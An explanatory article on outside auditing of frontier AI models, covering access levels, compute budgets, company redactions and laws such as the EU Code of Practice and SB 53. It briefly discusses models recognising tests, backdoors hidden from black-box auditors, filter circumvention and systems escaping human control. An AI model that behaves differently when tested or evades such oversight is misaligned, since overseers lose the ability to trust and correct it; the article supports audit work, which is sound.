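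Evaluators have tried other remedies. In March 2026, METR (2026) compared the published version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with the original and judged whether the redactions were justified. Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI declined and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. It can, however, report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

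The record also leaves out evaluations that never took place. Companies decide whom to invite and what to let them study, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff members that Transluce sends. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this influenced judgement calls in the drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

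In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't normally make structured claims about safety that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. She also argues that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity.

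### The companies' reasons for restricting access

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said it redacted parts of METR's October assessment because the information could speed up other AI developers. That could be a safety concern, but it also matches the company's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which of the two was the reason for a particular redaction.

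Deeper access to a model carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and test its filters will learn how to get around them. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from employees who may already be busy with a release.

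Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. If it had been holding an unreleased model's weights at the time, the attackers would have had something far more valuable to steal.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, document rooms and one employee to deal with the evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic follow this approach by having evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment. But security doesn't explain all the limits. An evaluator in a secure room could read activations or fine-tune a model without taking the weights anywhere, and reading internal Slack messages requires no access to the model.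 OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

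## What audit proposals and rules ask for

Proposals for AI audits usually describe in some detail what an auditor should be able to see, but few say how much computing power the auditor needs to use that access. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager started from the permissions that different kinds of study required. Later proposals mostly define general levels of access instead, and choose the level by how risky the model seems or how much confidence people need in the result. That level may be too low for checking a particular claim, or far higher than the check requires.

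### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for testing one model's dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for auditing a whole company. Its table of levels mentions logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities.

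| Level | Access | Time | Confidence it is meant to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies and chains of thought from several versions of the model, some without safety training or filters; outline of training and safeguards | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; finds obvious vulnerabilities |
| AL2 | AL1, plus log-probabilities, fine-tuning, sampling settings and filter responses | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of ability and better-aimed attacks |
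| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients, the filters themselves, details of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate results |
| AAL-1 | API access to several versions, with logits and chains of thought; a little internal information | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Months | Detects negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
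| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data, records of computing use, relevant internal messages | Several years | Detects most concealment and large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4 | Full access for several audit teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Detects deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

The same level number means different things on the two scales, although some of the same people worked on both. An AAL-1 auditor sees logits, while an AL1 auditor doesn't even get log-probabilities. AL3 could describe a five-week test of one model, whereas AAL-3 means years of oversight of an entire company.

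Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because an auditor can be right about one model and still give a false impression of the risk. The company may have tested its public product carefully while its staff use an internal model with broader permissions. It may also relax a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. An auditor who has only a set of weights would struggle to notice either. The proposal therefore combines periodic audits with continuous monitoring, and findings would expire once their assumptions no longer hold.

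Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-1 resembles the outside testing that some companies already allow, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) points out. In January 2026, the group thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. Contributors to the proposal include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out some of these audits.

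### Compute and the claim being checked

Charnock and colleagues' levels leave out computing power. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have "sufficient compute" to run evaluations, repeat them and run them in parallel, but they don't suggest an amount for any level. They write more about the company's computing power, which an auditor would track to find undisclosed training runs.

The AAL proposal's cost estimates suggest that a small auditor's chips would be a minor expense. The estimates are roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, all with very high uncertainty. The reference budget costs about $18,500 at the AWS list price, which is about 3% to 6% of the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit.

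For some claims, though, an auditor's conclusion depends on how much compute it has. An auditor with everything on the AL3 list could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a few demonstrations for almost nothing, but reinforcement learning on long agent tasks would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, or $117,000. Two auditors with identical AL3 access could reach different conclusions about a capability ceiling because only one could afford the reinforcement learning. An auditor checking that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 needs only about 3,000 samples with no failures, and AL1 access is more than enough for that.

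Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. This is a sensible way to ration scarce access, but the size of an update doesn't determine what access an auditor needs. For example, a developer might say that a minor update changed only the attention matrices. An auditor can check that in minutes with both sets of weights, but not through an AL1 interface. The paper does allow companies to mix levels, and it leaves open which evaluation methods need deeper access.

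The assurance levels come closer to specific claims because each has a sample conclusion. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that, in three weeks of API testing, they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor can also use statistical signatures to check that the company has deployed the models it submitted. At AAL-3, the auditor might confirm that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. But a company that wants only one of these claims checked would still have to work out which parts of the level matter for that claim.

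AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, ties evaluators' access more directly to the claim they are checking. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). For example, it recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if users can. The standard sets minimum conditions instead of levels of access, and the evaluator and the company still have to agree on what counts as sufficient.

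The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) links to work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as examples of early adoption of the AEF-1 standard. Critics have concentrated on the standard's independence rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. More access doesn't solve that problem, and may make it worse by giving the evaluator more to lose.

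### What the rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes furthest in specifying what evaluators should receive. Companies sign it voluntarily to show how they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues describe several of its provisions:

- Evaluators should have "appropriate" access to the model.
- They should receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, where these are relevant to the risk and the method.
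- At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.
- Outside evaluators who monitor a model after release should get the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their chains of thought.

"Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think their three levels correspond to these three standards, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. Best practice here means the techniques that model providers generally accept as best, so the standard depends partly on the industry it is supposed to regulate. If most providers allow only black-box testing, a company can argue that black-box testing is appropriate.

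The Code also calls for adequate compute budgets but gives no figure. Twenty business days, or four weeks, on the reference server would give an evaluator 5,376 GPU-hours at a cost of about $37,000. That is enough for many fine-tuning runs but far too little for a thousand agent tasks of 10 million tokens with eight attempts each. Because the Code links information to the risk and the evaluation method, a regulator could reasonably interpret "adequate" compute as depending on them too.

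Signatories must also describe outside evaluations in their reports to regulators and keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These records could help later auditors check earlier audits.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside evaluators, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The law doesn't entitle evaluators to any particular access, time or compute.

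Members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. It is one of many American proposals in this area. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A law that required an audit without specifying the auditor's access or resources could have that effect, because a company could point to a favourable report from an auditor who had no way to find the problem.

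### The dispute over deeper access

Developers generally accept outside assessment but want to decide where it is appropriate. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. It says its members use them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company.

Deeper access raises the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues point to legal obstacles, such as export controls that may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Access to data can also expose personal information about people outside the company. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, gives the example of an auditor who needs loan applicants'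 personal data to test a lending system for discrimination.

Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can choose which secrets to share. A company that wants to protect its training methods could offer deeper access to the model and less information about how it was made. But some kinds of access have no substitute. They note that a backdoor is very hard to find through a black-box interface, even if the evaluator has the entire dataset.

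They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often invite outside assessments that no law requires. This evidence is weaker than it seems because most of those assessments were black-box, and a company may find it worthwhile to let outsiders prompt its model for a week without wanting them to examine its gradients.

Company mergers are a more useful precedent. Brundage and colleagues describe how a potential buyer can use a "clean team", whose members see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has tried to systematise such arrangements with a matrix of access types and security risks. Google supported the project.

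In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators also need to keep their unpublished test questions secret. If an evaluator sends 500 unpublished hacking tasks through a developer's API, the developer then has the tasks. If they end up in the next model's training data, a high score on them will be weak evidence of that model's general ability.

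Who runs the model therefore affects whose secrets are at risk. An auditor with a copy of the weights can keep the tests private, but the developer loses control of the model. If the developer runs the tests, the weights stay safe, but the developer may see the tests. Secure enclaves could protect both the weights and the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this using PySyft on H100 GPUs, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

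Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because models can recognise tests. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument can be judged separately from that interest. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends standard access for independent evaluators and says developers should keep models' written reasoning readable. Readable reasoning could help auditors who have no access to activations, provided it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

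### Access without a test

In September 2026, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluation. They wanted companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to give evaluators the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff. They also wanted evaluators to be able to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, and not to lose funding over an unflattering result.

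The letter asks for the same systems, data and tools that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, but doesn't mention computing power. An evaluator could argue that an internal team's compute allowance is one of its tools, and a company could just as easily disagree.

Some writers doubt that access is the main problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. Cotra (2026) thinks outside groups could usefully verify companies' commitments, but worries that people talk about "auditing" and "verifying" as if the science were more advanced than it is. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Even with unlimited access, an evaluator would still have to decide what to measure and what result would count as safe.

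Experiments support this worry. In AuditBench, several white-box tools gave investigators worse results than ordinary chat on the models that were hardest to audit. But these results don't justify delaying access until the methods are ready. Researchers used open models to develop most of the methods that do work, and they need access to the most capable closed models to find out how well the methods work there.

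According to UK AISI's summary, the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators who are short of time, compute and access to start by asking which decision the evaluation will inform. An auditor with one server might therefore skip a broad set of benchmarks and run one fine-tuning experiment that could change a decision to release the model.

### Supplying small auditors with compute

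The simplest way to give an auditor more compute is to run its tests on the developer's chips, as OpenAI did by giving METR credits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists security measures for work inside a company, including company-managed devices, activity logs and escorted access. It also says that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. Activity logs, for example, help a company catch someone copying the weights, but they also reveal which behaviours the auditor suspects. An agreement could give the logs to a security team that is separate from the people who develop the model, or let the auditor run some tests without anyone at the company reading the results.

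*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes the strongest demand for independent compute. It says each participant in a joint testing programme should have written, multi-year terms that give it model access and compute directly, not only through the lead organisation's platform. The paper applies this standard to Kenya, which got access through a joint test of AI agents. The public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. An evaluator in that position may be unable to repeat a test after the exercise ends.

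Other proposals would make evaluators less dependent on money from the company they evaluate. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first instalment. That would stop any one company from cutting off funding to an evaluator that criticizes it, though the industry might still influence the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would fund and accredit evaluators.

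A compute fund that gave 50 small auditors the reference budget would cost $925,000 at the AWS list price, slightly less than Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a single AAL-2 audit. But the fund would mainly help auditors of open models, because an auditor of a closed model can't use a rented server unless the developer allows the weights to leave its own machines.

Public computing clusters have the same limitation. SB 53 provides for a group to plan a California cluster called CalCompute. If the state builds it, university auditors could use it to test open models at a scale they can't afford today. A developer would probably want strict security before allowing an unreleased model to run there.

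Auditors can also save compute by sharing results. If ten auditors each ran the programme of nine agent benchmarks described earlier, they would use about 8,000 GPU-hours. Instead, one auditor could run it in about 800 GPU-hours and publish the transcripts, and the others could check the scoring or look for different problems. They would still depend on the first auditor's scaffold, and a weak one would make the model look less capable to all of them. Some material is also too dangerous to publish. In another article that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours openness about methods but would withhold details such as hazardous biology questions and successful jailbreaks.

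Audit cards, proposed by Staufer and colleagues in 2025, are standard summaries of who carried out an evaluation, what it covered, which methods and resources the evaluators had, and who reviewed the work. They would make it easier to judge other people's results. For a capability-ceiling claim, a useful card would state what access the auditor had and how much elicitation went into the best score. A reader could then tell whether a model stayed below 50% after 1,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning or because the auditor had only an API and three days.
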